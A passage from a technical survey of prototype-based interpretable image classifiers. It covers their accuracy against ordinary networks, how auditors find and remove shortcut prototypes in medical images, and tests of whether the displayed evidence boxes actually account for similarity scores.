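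### Adding prototypes to a finished network

Many organisations already have a trained network and would prefer to keep it. Several recent methods leave the backbone unchanged and add prototypes afterwards. In some of these methods the prototypes compute the decision, and in others they only describe it.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) replaces the end of the network. It first learns about ten times as many prototypes as there are classes, moving each one towards the patches closest to it. It then trains a new final part that compares every patch with these prototypes and computes the decision by adding up the best matches with non-negative weights. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these need not coincide with any real patch, because each one settles near the middle of a group of patches.

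The result is a new classifier whose answers can differ from the old one's. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 80.9% to 77.9%. A hospital could adopt such a classifier for future patients after validating it again, but could not use it to explain a diagnosis the old network had already made.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) leaves the network's answers unchanged. It rotates the latent space so that each position in the list responds, as far as possible, to one visual feature, and applies the same rotation to the final weights, so the two changes cancel out. An image generator then produces pictures that strongly activate each position, and the user sees these as "prototypes". The network never compares an input with them, so they only describe the decision, like other post-hoc explanations. EPIC, an earlier method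 from the same group, works similarly but shows crops from real images. ProDG needs no real images, which could help where patient data are confidential, though a generator trained on few medical scans may produce poor pictures of them.

A rotation that leaves the network's answers unchanged can still change the explanation. In the invented four-cell network from the Grad-CAM illustration, the averaged list was (1.5, 1) and the weights were (2, −1), so the two positions contributed 3 and −1 to a malignant score of 2. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees changes the averaged list to about (1.77, −0.35) and the weights to about (0.71, −2.12). The contributions are now 1.25 and 0.75, which still add up to 2, but the explanation now gives two reasons for malignancy instead of one for and one against. ProDG chooses the rotation that best separates visual features. This is a sensible choice, but nothing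 in the network makes it more correct than any other rotation. ProDG's ranking of positions also sets negative values to zero, so it would leave out the 0.75.

### Accuracy against an ordinary network

The table compares prototype models with ordinary networks that use the same backbone, tested on the same bird photographs. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network like ResNet, but newer.

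| Prototype model | Backbone | Prototype model's accuracy | Ordinary network's accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 84.5% | Janusz and colleagues |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 88.4% | Janusz and colleagues |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 84.2% | Carretero and colleagues |
| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | 85.4% | 86.9% | Janusz and colleagues |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | 88.4% | Janusz and colleagues |
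| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% | Carretero and colleagues |

PIP-Net has the same accuracy in both papers, but it is four points behind the ordinary network in one and level with it in the other. The difference comes entirely from how well the researchers trained the ordinary network. With ResNet-50, the ordinary network's reported accuracy on birds varies even more, from 72.6% (Carretero and colleagues) to 78.7% (Borycki and colleagues) to 84.5% (Janusz and colleagues). PIP-Net's 82.0% is higher than the first two figures and lower than the third.

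Carretero and colleagues' conclusion that OPAL outperforms ordinary networks is open to some doubt. In their tests, two larger versions of ConvNeXt scored 81.7% and 82.1% on birds, below the smallest version, which suggests that 30 rounds of training with one fixed learning rate did not suit the larger ones. OPAL's 85.6% is also below the 88.4% that Janusz and colleagues obtained from an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny.

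The backbone's earlier training also affects accuracy. Both 2026 comparisons list 85.5% for ProtoPool on birds, but Schlinge and colleagues measured 67.3%. The original 85.5% came from a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, whereas Schlinge and colleagues started from ImageNet pretraining. They also used fewer numbers to represent each patch, and expected lower scores than the original papers reported.

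Willard, Moffett and colleagues (2024) used their software framework, ProtoPNeXt, to improve the original ProtoPNet design. With a systematic search for good training settings and a similarity measure based on angles, it became more accurate on birds than the later prototype models it was compared with. A difference of one or two points in published accuracy may therefore partly reflect tuning, and is a weak reason to choose one design over another.

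The better prototype models are now between zero and about four percentage points less accurate than the strongest ordinary networks at classifying birds. On ImageNet, ProtoQuant lost between 0.6 and 3 points, depending on the backbone. A hospital would have to measure the loss on its own task, putting equal effort into both models, because a loss of four points would mean 40 more wrong answers per 1,000 patients.

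### How much there is to read, and how stable it is

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net four times each on different parts of the data, all with a ResNet-50 backbone. The values after the ± sign are standard deviations across the four runs.

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on birds | 70.2% ± 1.3 | 67.3% ± 0.2 | 74.0% ± 0.6 |
| Accuracy on cars | 82.6% ± 1.1 | 83.3% ± 0.6 | 85.8% ± 0.3 |
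| Prototypes in the bird model | 2,000 | 205 | 858 ± 77 |
| Active prototypes per bird image | 1,348 ± 147 | 168 ± 15 | 68 ± 0.3 |
| Active prototypes per image, ten kinds of animal | 16 ± 4 | 3 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 |
| Negative weights per positive weight, birds | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity score exceeds a tenth of the highest score in the image. This threshold exaggerates how many prototypes a reader has to check in ProtoPNet, because ProtoPNet's scores fall slowly at large distances and even a poor match can pass. PIP-Net has about 70 active prototypes on every dataset, probably because each of the 49 cells is assigned mostly to one or two prototypes, whatever the task. ProtoPool was much easier to read than PIP-Net on the dataset with only ten kinds of animal.

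The final weights better show what explains a single class score. In both ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, about 99.3% of these weights were practically zero on the bird task, which leaves roughly 14 per species. An auditor could read 14 weights, but would have to repeat this for every rival species to see why each scored lower. Schlinge and colleagues got ProtoPNet's weights this sparse only by starting the weights that link prototypes to other classes at 0. With the original starting value of −0.5, the penalty did not shrink them to zero. An auditor of a ProtoPNet trained in the original way may therefore find many more small deductions from each score.

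Chen's team had proposed a pruning step to remove prototypes that show background. In the new tests, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the overlap with the background hardly changed.

Accuracy on birds and cars varied little between runs. It varied much more on a task with 49 visible attributes of animals, such as stripes, where the standard deviation was 6.5 points for ProtoPool and 2.7 for PIP-Net. Two models with the same accuracy may still have learned different prototypes, so an auditor has to inspect a model again after it is retrained.

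### Beyond birds and cars

Elhadri and colleagues started from 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and selected 53 published in leading journals and conferences between 2019 and 2025. Forty-two deal with images, four with sequences and two with text. There is one paper each on graphs, sound, video, images combined with language, and other combinations of data. The count misses work in smaller venues, but it shows that little of the evidence comes from data other than images.

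Researchers have applied prototype image models to chest X-rays, breast tumours, brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, bone fractures (with PIP-Net) and damaged power lines. With other kinds of data, it is less clear what to show the user. For example, one model surveyed by Elhadri and colleagues combines several kinds of measurement over time, and nobody can turn its prototypes back into something a person can look at.

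Tables are easier to display because their columns have names. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) presents MEDIC, a network that sorts each laboratory value into one of three ranges and selects small groups of columns. It then compares each group with prototypes taken from real patients. A prototype might read "bilirubin between 0.79 and 3.43, no enlarged liver". For three small datasets, MEDIC ended up with 8 to 14 distinct prototypes. It scored 0.689 on liver cirrhosis, against 0.684 for the best standard model and 0.656 for a simple decision tree. On diabetes it scored 0.737, against 0.733 for the tree, so a builder might reasonably prefer the simpler tree there.

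Because the prototypes are in words, a reader can find faults in them. Five of the 14 cirrhosis prototypes use the number of days a patient spent in the study. In the source data, that period ends with death, a transplant or the end of the study, so a doctor could not know its length when making a prediction. The published example also shows that a patient can have a high similarity score without meeting a prototype's conditions. One patient's second-closest prototype has a similarity of 0.846 and requires a normal-sized liver, high cholesterol, high copper and no spider-like blood vessels on the skin, but the patient meets only the last condition. MEDIC, like ProtoPNet, measures similarity in latent space, which a reader cannot tell from the wording of the prototypes.

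For control tasks, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) added prototypes to trained agents in simulated environments, such as a car on a race track. People chose example situations as the prototypes, and the agents had to select their actions by comparing the current situation with these examples. The agents performed about as well as before. Such tasks have only a few possible actions, which keeps the number of prototypes small.

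Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) attached prototypes to language models such as BERT to classify texts. BERT has at most a few hundred million weights, and the largest image backbone in the 2026 comparisons, ConvNeXt-Large, has about 200 million. Current large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and none of the studies discussed here demonstrates a prototype model at that scale.

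A prototype-based language model would be difficult to audit for reasons beyond its size. A bird classifier chooses once among 200 species, while a language model chooses the next piece of text from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries, hundreds of times for a single answer. With ten prototypes per entry, the model would have a million prototypes, and it would produce a new score sheet for every piece of text. Even if it were accurate, an auditor would need some other way to summarise why it gave the answer as a whole.

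## Inspecting and correcting a trained prototype model

A prototype model for images may use only about a hundred prototypes, few enough for one person to look through. If one of them represents a ruler or a strip of sky, that person can switch it off by setting its weights to zero, an option that an ordinary classifier doesn't offer.

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, tried this on a public collection of skin-lesion photographs with a known flaw. Half of the benign images include coloured patches for calibrating colour, and none of the malignant ones do. They trained PIP-Net, which gives a class points for the prototypes it finds and never subtracts any, on 16,998 benign and 2,192 malignant images. It correctly classified 94.1% of the test images, including 97.7% of the benign and 67.0% of the malignant ones,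 but these figures don't show whether it relied on the patches.

### The inspection, step by step

The auditor first lists every prototype that has a non-zero weight for at least one class, along with its weights, and sorts the list by weight to put the most influential prototypes at the top. The skin-lesion model had 119 such prototypes (another passage in the paper gives 113), and an average test image contained about 14 of them. For a ProtoPNet, the list should also include negative weights.

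The auditor then views several strong matches for each prototype, along with the full images they come from. If ten patches show ten different lesions and the same coloured disc, the prototype probably represents the disc. Including a few weaker matches helps, since a prototype may respond to more than one thing.

Next, the auditor marks the prototypes that show background, artefacts or duplicates. Duplicates are harmless in themselves, but if ten prototypes show the same artefact, removing one leaves nine in place. Some prototypes will not fit any category. Elhadri and colleagues point out that people struggle to judge a prototype that represents several concepts at once, and that prototype models of medical images often miss the relevant region.

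Nauta's team already had outlines of the coloured patches, so they could use a rule to identify the prototypes related to them. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where the model found it overlapped with a coloured patch. Forty-three prototypes, more than a third of the total, met this condition. Without outlines, a person could have sorted the prototypes by eye.

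When someone disputes a decision, the auditor can trace it to the prototypes that contributed most of the points. In one example, the researchers pasted a coloured patch into a photograph of a malignant lesion. The model gave "benign" 271.7 points and "malignant" 48.1. When they switched off the patch-related prototypes, the benign score fell to 0.2 and the malignant score stayed the same, so those prototypes had supplied almost all the points for the wrong answer.

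Before changing the model, the auditor should check that the suspected feature affects decisions in general. When Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches into the 361 malignant test images, the share that the model classified correctly dropped from 67.0% to 9.1%. They then set the weights of all patch-related prototypes to zero, without retraining the model, and repeated the tests.

| Test images | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
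|---|---|---|
| All, unaltered | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |

The correction slightly lowered the model's overall accuracy. The corrected model misclassified about 27 more benign lesions and recognised about 8 more malignant ones. The ordinary test set cannot measure the benefit, because a coloured patch predicts the right answer there too. The last step of the inspection therefore needs images without the suspected shortcut, or images in which it appears equally often in every class.

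The removal also reduced accuracy somewhat on benign lesions without a coloured patch beside them. The 20% rule may explain this, because it would have removed a prototype that overlapped with coloured patches in a quarter of its matches, along with any legitimate evidence the prototype provided in the other three quarters. The corrected model still misses about three in ten malignant lesions, a weakness that has little to do with the patches.

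### Fractures, casts and emergency beds

Nauta and colleagues applied the same inspection to X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Their hip model was 94.0% accurate, but 20 of its 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to one X-ray view. Emergency room staff take that view when a patient cannot move, often because of a broken hip. The edge of the bed is visible in some of the images.

After the researchers switched these 20 prototypes off, the model gave both classes a score of zero for roughly half of the images with that view, and so abstained. The view itself had been its only evidence of a fracture in those images. Immobility is a real clinical sign, but the emergency staff already know that the patient cannot move, and they want the model to read the bone.

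The prototypes also exposed faults in the data. One prototype for ankle fractures responded to casts and splints, which appear in follow-up X-rays that the researchers had meant to exclude. In a third collection, where metal implants count as abnormal, a prototype for them matched an image labelled "normal". PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it uses any class labels, so even a prototype that ends up with no weight can reveal a problem, such as text in the corner of an X-ray that might identify a patient.

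Some prototypes agreed with medical practice. The most frequent one in the ankle model marked fractures of the fibula that surgeons classify as Weber type B, though the training labels recorded only whether there was a fracture. Others remained unclear even with a trauma surgeon's help. The most influential hip prototype always marked the joint between the thigh bone and its socket, while the fracture often lay slightly lower. The researchers suggest that it may respond to worn bone, which is more common in older patients and so a plausible sign of fracture risk, but they did not confirm this. An auditor should list such prototypes separately and test them by editing images.

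### Feedback that the model must not forget

Setting weights to zero changes nothing else in the network. If the developers later train it further on the same images, the same fault can return. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed ProtoPDebug to prevent this in ProtoPNets. A user looks at the training images that match each prototype best. If the match shows an artefact or background, the program cuts out that region and adds it to a set of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all. The user can also mark good matches as patches to keep. The network then trains further with two extra terms in its loss:

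loss = ordinary ProtoPNet loss + λ_f · forget + λ_r · remember

forget = average over classes of the highest similarity between any prototype of the class and any forbidden patch

remember = −(average over classes of the lowest similarity between any prototype of the class and any patch to keep)

Suppose a lesion classifier has two classes and the user has forbidden a patch with a ruler for the malignant class only. One malignant prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.01 from that patch, which gives a similarity of 4.61. Dividing by the number of classes gives a forgetting term of about 2.3. Moving the prototype to a squared distance of 1 lowers the similarity to 0.69 and the term to about 0.35. With λ_f at 100, the value in the bird experiments, this move reduces the loss by almost 200, so training strongly favors it. Only the highest similarity counts, so improving the other prototypes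 does not offset one bad one.

The researchers tested the method on five bird species whose recognition depended heavily on the background. In each round, a new group of ten lay people judged whether the highlighted patches showed the bird or its surroundings. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. The program treated a patch as background if at least 80% of the group judged that it showed the surroundings.

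At first, several prototypes showed branches or sky. Most of these did not return after the first correction, but one species acquired a prototype that showed the sea. After the second round, the participants accepted every prototype. The revised version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* reports that the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's images that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The share of prototype activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90. Two species gained 0.26 in F1, while another gained only 0.01.

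The second test used the COVID-19 X-rays from DeGrave's study of shortcuts, with feedback from within the research team. Over four rounds, F1 on X-rays from other sources more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.54. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so a program that labelled every image positive would have an F1 of 0.51 for the positive class. If the researchers also computed F1 for the positive class, the corrected model was barely better than such a program.

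### Experts who mark the relevant region

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) warn in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* that when only whole images are labelled, every patch of an abnormal endoscopy image receives the label "abnormal", so the prototypes may come to represent the surroundings instead of the lesion.

IAIA-BL, a version of ProtoPNet that Barnett and colleagues published in 2021 for masses in mammograms, uses more detailed labels. An expert marks the relevant pixels in a training image, and the loss penalises prototypes that respond elsewhere:

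penalty for one image = Σ (own-class prototypes) ‖(1 − m) × a‖ + Σ (other prototypes) ‖a‖

Here a is the map of a prototype's similarity scores over the image, m is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the resulting vector. The training program averages the penalty over the images and multiplies it by a small constant.

Suppose a malignant image has only four regions, and the expert has marked the first, which contains the lesion. A malignant prototype that scores (4, 3, 0, 0), where the 3 comes from a ruler, has a penalty of 3, because the score of 4 on the lesion is not penalized. A benign prototype that scores (1, 2, 2, 0) on the same image has a penalty of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, because prototypes of the wrong class should not respond anywhere. The method does not correct a prototype that responds to the wrong feature inside the marked region, such as a hair that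 crosses the lesion.

Bontempelli and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with ProtoPDebug on photographs of five bird species. They added coloured squares to the training images of three species, using a different colour for each, and left the test images clean. An uncorrected ProtoPNet learned the squares. IAIA-BL did no better than the uncorrected network with three annotated images, and even with every training image annotated it did not match the accuracy of a network trained without squares. ProtoPDebug matched that accuracy after one example of each square, though it sometimes learned a prototype for water instead.

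The comparison favours ProtoPDebug in one respect, because all the squares for a species look the same and a single forbidden patch describes them completely. A shortcut that varies from image to image, such as the lighting, would be harder to remove. The researchers also designed one of the two competing methods, and report that other settings of IAIA-BL's penalty gave inconsistent results. The methods differ more clearly in how much expert work they need. Marking pixels takes doctors' time for every image, and Nauta and colleagues consider it often unfeasible, whereas one judgement about a prototype applies wherever that prototype appears.

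### Choosing among equally accurate models

Many models can fit the same data about equally well, and statisticians call the collection of them a Rashomon set. Suppose a ruler prototype and an irregular-border prototype receive the same similarity score on every training image. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 then give identical class scores on those images. A doctor who objects to rulers can pick the model that gives the ruler prototype a weight of 0 and the border prototype a weight of 2.

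*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), by Donnelly, Guo and colleagues, turns this idea into a tool called Proto-RSet. It computes a useful sample of the full set of accurate ProtoPNets and searches it for a model that meets the user's demands. It found such models within seconds across several datasets and backbones, and the models stayed accurate in a user study. In a case study on skin lesions, reasonable feedback improved accuracy. The tool also identified changes that would unavoidably reduce accuracy.

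Users can therefore try out a correction while they look at the prototypes, without waiting for the network to retrain. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) note in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that Proto-RSet can add new prototypes only by picking patches at random.

A change can be right even when it triggers a warning that accuracy would fall. If every malignant lesion in the data has a ruler beside it, removing the ruler prototype may well lower accuracy on those data, but the doctor would still be right to request it. An auditor can take the warning as a sign that the model depends heavily on that prototype, and should then measure how removing it affects accuracy on images without rulers.

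### Why a deleted prototype can leave the shortcut behind

Removing a ruler prototype removes only that prototype's contribution to the class score. The backbone still encodes the ruler, and the remaining prototypes can respond to it. Suppose a "dark border" prototype scores 3 on a lesion alone and 4 when a ruler lies next to it, because the backbone's features for that region partly reflect its surroundings. If this prototype has a weight of 1.5, the ruler still adds 1.5 points to the malignant score.

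The skin-lesion results do not rule out such an effect. The corrected PIP-Net correctly classified 69.3% of the unaltered malignant images but 65.7% of those with a pasted patch, a difference of about 13 images. The pasted patches may have covered part of the lesions, or some of the remaining prototypes may still have responded to them. The model also still classified almost all benign images with a patch correctly, although the average number of relevant prototypes it found in each fell from 13.6 to 2.6. Nauta and colleagues conclude that it had learned enough valid evidence in addition to the patches. These lesions may be easy to recognise, or the photographs may share some other feature, such as their lighting. Erasing the patches from the benign images would show whether the patches still affected the model's decisions.

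Enouen and Galhotra measured how removing prototypes affects accuracy. They used images in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Six people inspected PIP-Net's prototypes and removed those they considered spurious. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy for the combination of bird and background on which the model did worst.

| Correction | Average accuracy | Worst combination |
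|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 71.9% |
| Removal | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 92.4% | 72.5% |
| ProtoPDebug | 92.5% | 71.6% |
| CBDebug | 93.7% | 79.4% |

Removal helped a little, and retraining on the same images undid most of the gain. The differences between the first four rows are no larger than the variation between runs, so those rows cannot be ranked. But the relearning is visible in a second type of model, which scores images for concepts described in words. Its most important concepts for water birds had included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After people removed the background concepts and the model was retrained, "sea" and "water" replaced them, and "bamboo" appeared among the concepts for land birds.

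Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well as the model. It uses the rejected prototypes to measure how strongly each training image contains the unwanted feature. It then shuffles the class labels in a copy of the data to break the link between the feature and the class. For each image, it estimates the probability η that the image's combination of feature and label comes from the shuffled copy, and it weights the image by η / (1 − η) in retraining.

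For example, a dataset might have 50 benign and 50 malignant images, with a coloured patch in 45 of the benign and 5 of the malignant ones. Shuffling the labels leaves about 25 images in each of the four combinations. A benign image with a patch gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and a malignant image with a patch gets 25/5, or 5. Each of these two groups now counts as 25 images, so the patch no longer predicts the class.

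Weights cannot help if a combination is missing, as in the skin-lesion photographs, where no malignant image had a patch. CBDebug therefore also pastes examples of the rejected prototypes into some training images without changing their labels. This brought the accuracy for the worst combination to 79.4%, still 14 points below the average.

ProtoPDebug did well in its designers' experiments but brought no improvement in this one, which used a different prototype model and different birds. In both cases, the team that ran the comparison had designed the winning method. An auditor choosing between the two methods would do better to try both on the model being audited.

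### When the feedback is wrong

Corrections can also make a model worse. In the model with concepts described in words, removing concepts without retraining lowered accuracy for the worst combination from 25.8% to 13.9%. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this model, with only about 10 to 30 concepts, had relied on the background instead of the birds, so removal left little useful evidence. When a language model chose the concepts to remove, this accuracy fell to 2.5%. Retraining with CBDebug raised it to 51.9% with human feedback and 58.3% with the language model's, though the results varied widely between runs.

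They also warn that inaccurate or malicious feedback can cancel the gains. Lay people can tell a bird from a branch, but even specialists found the hip prototype on the joint hard to judge. A doctor who rejected it because it missed the fracture might remove a valid sign of weak bone. If the developers keep the old version of the model, they can compare it with the new one on new images and reverse the change.

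Some recent systems for chest X-rays let a doctor draw a box around a finding to direct the model's attention to it. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) points out that if the model associates the region with a different finding, the box can strengthen that wrong association. The paper's prototype model, also called GRAPE, therefore compares each finding's average similarity inside the box before applying the feedback. For example, if the doctor's label, "active tuberculosis", averages 0.40 and "old tuberculosis" averages 0.52, the program issues a warning because the difference exceeds the limit of 0.05.

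At a favourable setting, the check caught 85% of simulated wrong annotations. It caught far fewer when the researchers limited false alarms to a level that a clinic might accept. No doctors took part in this test. The check detects only disagreement between the doctor and the model, so it will flag a doctor's correct annotation when the model is wrong and miss a mistake that both make.

In the same study, the researchers checked whether the point of highest similarity on X-rays with active tuberculosis fell inside the area that experts had marked as diseased. It did so in about 12% of cases for GRAPE and about 5% for PIP-Net, although PIP-Net's F1 score for the diagnosis was 0.96. The coarse 7 by 7 grid makes precise localisation difficult and may account for some of the misses. Even so, a doctor who judged these prototypes by their strongest match would usually be looking outside the marked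 area.

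## Checking that the displayed evidence accounts for the decision

A prototype model usually shows a box on the new image, a box on a training image, and a score for the match between them. For most of the models tested so far, it isn't safe to assume that the pixels inside the first box produced the score, though a doctor will naturally do so. If the model shows only its ten best matches, the doctor may also assume that those ten determine the decision, which is no safer for most of these models. An auditor can test both assumptions.

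### Why a small box can stand for a large area

To draw the box, a program enlarges ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the image, as if each cell described only the pixels in the same position. But a cell's score can depend on a much larger area of the image, called the cell's receptive field.

The receptive field grows with every layer that combines neighbouring positions. At full resolution, a layer that combines each position with its eight neighbours widens the field by two pixels. In a 7 by 7 grid, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so the same kind of layer widens the field by 64 pixels. Four such layers would add 256 pixels, more than the width of the image.

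Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated the receptive fields of the backbones used in earlier prototype models. For most of them, the average field covered 100% of the image. The smallest average was about 70%, for VGG-19, an older backbone. The usual box encloses only the top 5% of pixels in the enlarged map.

The enlargement also does not depend on how the network is built. If a layer swapped the rows and columns of the grid, a match with a bird's head in the top right corner would appear in the bottom left, and the program would draw the box there. Ordinary backbones keep positions roughly in order, but the program cannot check this. Enlarging the grid turns 49 scores into 50,176 smoothly varying values, which can make it look as if someone had measured the importance of every pixel.

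Recent papers still make strong claims about where the evidence lies in an image. Carretero and colleagues, for example, call the image patch behind each value in OPAL the exact evidence for that value. They are right about the grid cell, because OPAL takes each value from a single cell, but this does not establish which pixels determined the cell's numbers.

A large receptive field does not prove that the box is wrong, however, because it includes every pixel that could affect the score, even if most of them have almost no influence. Measuring that influence requires experiments on the images.

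### Blacking out the highlighted pixels

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) blacked out the pixels that a map marked as most important for a match. They removed up to 2% of the image in small steps, recorded how much of the similarity score remained after each step, and averaged the results. The average is near 0 if the marked pixels mattered to the score and near 1 if they did not.

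They compared the enlarged grid with a random map as a baseline and with two saliency methods, SmoothGrad and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). Both methods were applied to the similarity score instead of the class score. PRP divides the similarity score among the inputs of each layer, working back to the pixels. The table gives the results for test photographs of birds, with a ResNet-50 backbone.

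| Map | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged grid | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| PRP | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.93 | 0.98 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged grid was hardly better than the random map. The methods differed less for ProtoPNet, probably because the researchers had cropped its photographs to the bird, so even a misplaced box was likely to land on it.

The misplaced boxes made ProtoTree seem to rely on background more than it did. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a displayed patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped with the bird. With the enlarged grid, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images appeared to show background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. With SmoothGrad, they were 8.7% and 14.5%, so the result still depends on the method used to place the boxes.

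When inspecting prototypes as described earlier, an auditor who trusted the usual boxes might have rejected a third of ProtoTree's prototypes for showing branches or sky, although most of those seem to respond to the bird. Before rejecting a prototype, the auditor should redraw it with another method, or erase the background and see whether the similarity score falls. An inaccurate box can also hide a real fault, for instance by framing a lesion when the ruler next to it produced much of the score.

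In a longer version of the test, blacking out less than 2% of the pixels removed 80% of the similarity score for ProtoPNet prototypes with a ResNet-50 backbone. The same drop took about 7% of the pixels for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19. A few pixels can therefore have most of the influence even when the receptive field covers the whole image, and a small box can be a fair summary if it is in the right place. But the black patches, like LIME's greyed-out regions, may lower the score regardless of what they cover. On the images that ProtoPNet's prototypes came from, blacking out random pixels left an average of only 77% of the score.

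### Changing only the surroundings

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether a prototype's score depends on pixels outside the box shown as evidence. For each bird photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the highest 10% of values in its enlarged activation map. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps with a limit on the total change, using gradients to find the changes that would lower the score the most. If everything that mattered were inside the box, the score would stay the same.

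In an ordinary ProtoPNet, the prototype's score fell by 23.7% on average, and the model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. On average, about 13 more prototypes of other species then scored higher than the one that had matched best. The box also moved, and the old and new boxes shared only about three quarters of their combined area.

These are the most harmful changes a program could find within the limit, and no natural background is likely to contain them. The 23.7% therefore does not measure the effect of a different branch behind the bird, which an auditor can test by replacing the branch. In another respect the test is lenient, because it bases the box on the top 10% of the map instead of the usual 5%, which leaves fewer pixels to change. The test does disprove the claim that the score depends only on the box.

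### Training a model to rely on the displayed region

Sacha and colleagues also propose two changes to training. The first is an alignment loss. The network processes an image twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's active region blacked out, and the loss penalises the difference between the two similarity maps:

alignment loss = ‖s − s̄‖

Here s is the map for the full image and s̄ is the map for the masked one. If an image had four cells with scores of (5, 1, 0, 0) before masking and (3, 1, 0, 0) after, the penalty would be 2. Training reduces the penalty by making the prototype depend more on the region that stays visible.

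The second change is masking. In half of the training images, the program covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, so the network cannot rely on distant clues.

The table compares each ordinary model with its best corrected version. TesNet, a 2021 prototype model, measures similarity by projecting a patch onto a prototype instead of using the distance between them. The researchers think this is why it was already fairly resistant.

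| Model | Fall in similarity score | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ordinary | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, corrected | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet, ordinary | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, corrected | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool, ordinary | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, corrected | 8.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree, ordinary | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
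| ProtoTree, corrected | 1.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

The alignment loss adds about 40% to the training time, while masking adds almost nothing. Giving the alignment loss too much weight can also reduce accuracy. At the highest setting, combined with masking, ProtoTree's accuracy on the original images fell to 72.4%. For ProtoPNet, masking alone reduced the fall in similarity to 5.0% and gave the best accuracy of all its versions, 78.6% on the original images and 77.0% on the changed ones. A developer might therefore try masking first.

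### Limiting what each patch can see

Training can reduce the influence of distant pixels but not rule it out. PixPNet, a model by Carmichael and colleagues, rules it out by design. Its backbone ends at an earlier layer, where each latent patch still has a small receptive field, and the program displays that whole field instead of an enlarged cell. Pixels outside the displayed region cannot affect the score because they have no connection to it.

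| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70% | 80.1% |
| VGG-16 | 53% | 79.8% |
| VGG-16, ended earlier | 16% | 76.4% |
| VGG-13 | 10% | 75.3% |

Reducing the receptive field from 70% to 10% of the image lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, though part of the difference may come from the change of backbone. The most accurate version has a receptive field of 100%, so its design gives no assurance about location. Published results for rival models may also be slightly too high. Carmichael and colleagues found that the code for ProtoPNet and its extensions used accuracy on the test images to guide training, while their own code used a separate set of images.

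They tested their maps by starting from an image of random pixels and restoring the original pixels in the order of importance given by each map. With the 10% version of PixPNet, the original similarity score returned after 13.0% of the pixels were restored. With the enlarged grid as a guide, it took 84.1%. PRP had done best in the blacking-out test, but on a version with a ResNet-50 backbone it did not recover the score until every pixel was restored, which was slightly worse than the enlarged grid. An auditor should therefore not choose a map based on a single test.

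*This actually looks like that*, a 2024 paper on a model called Proto-BagNets, also objects that ProtoPNet's cropped box does not match the receptive field, and expects the same fault in all models derived from ProtoPNet. In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues still list the mismatch as an open problem.

### Better maps for an existing design

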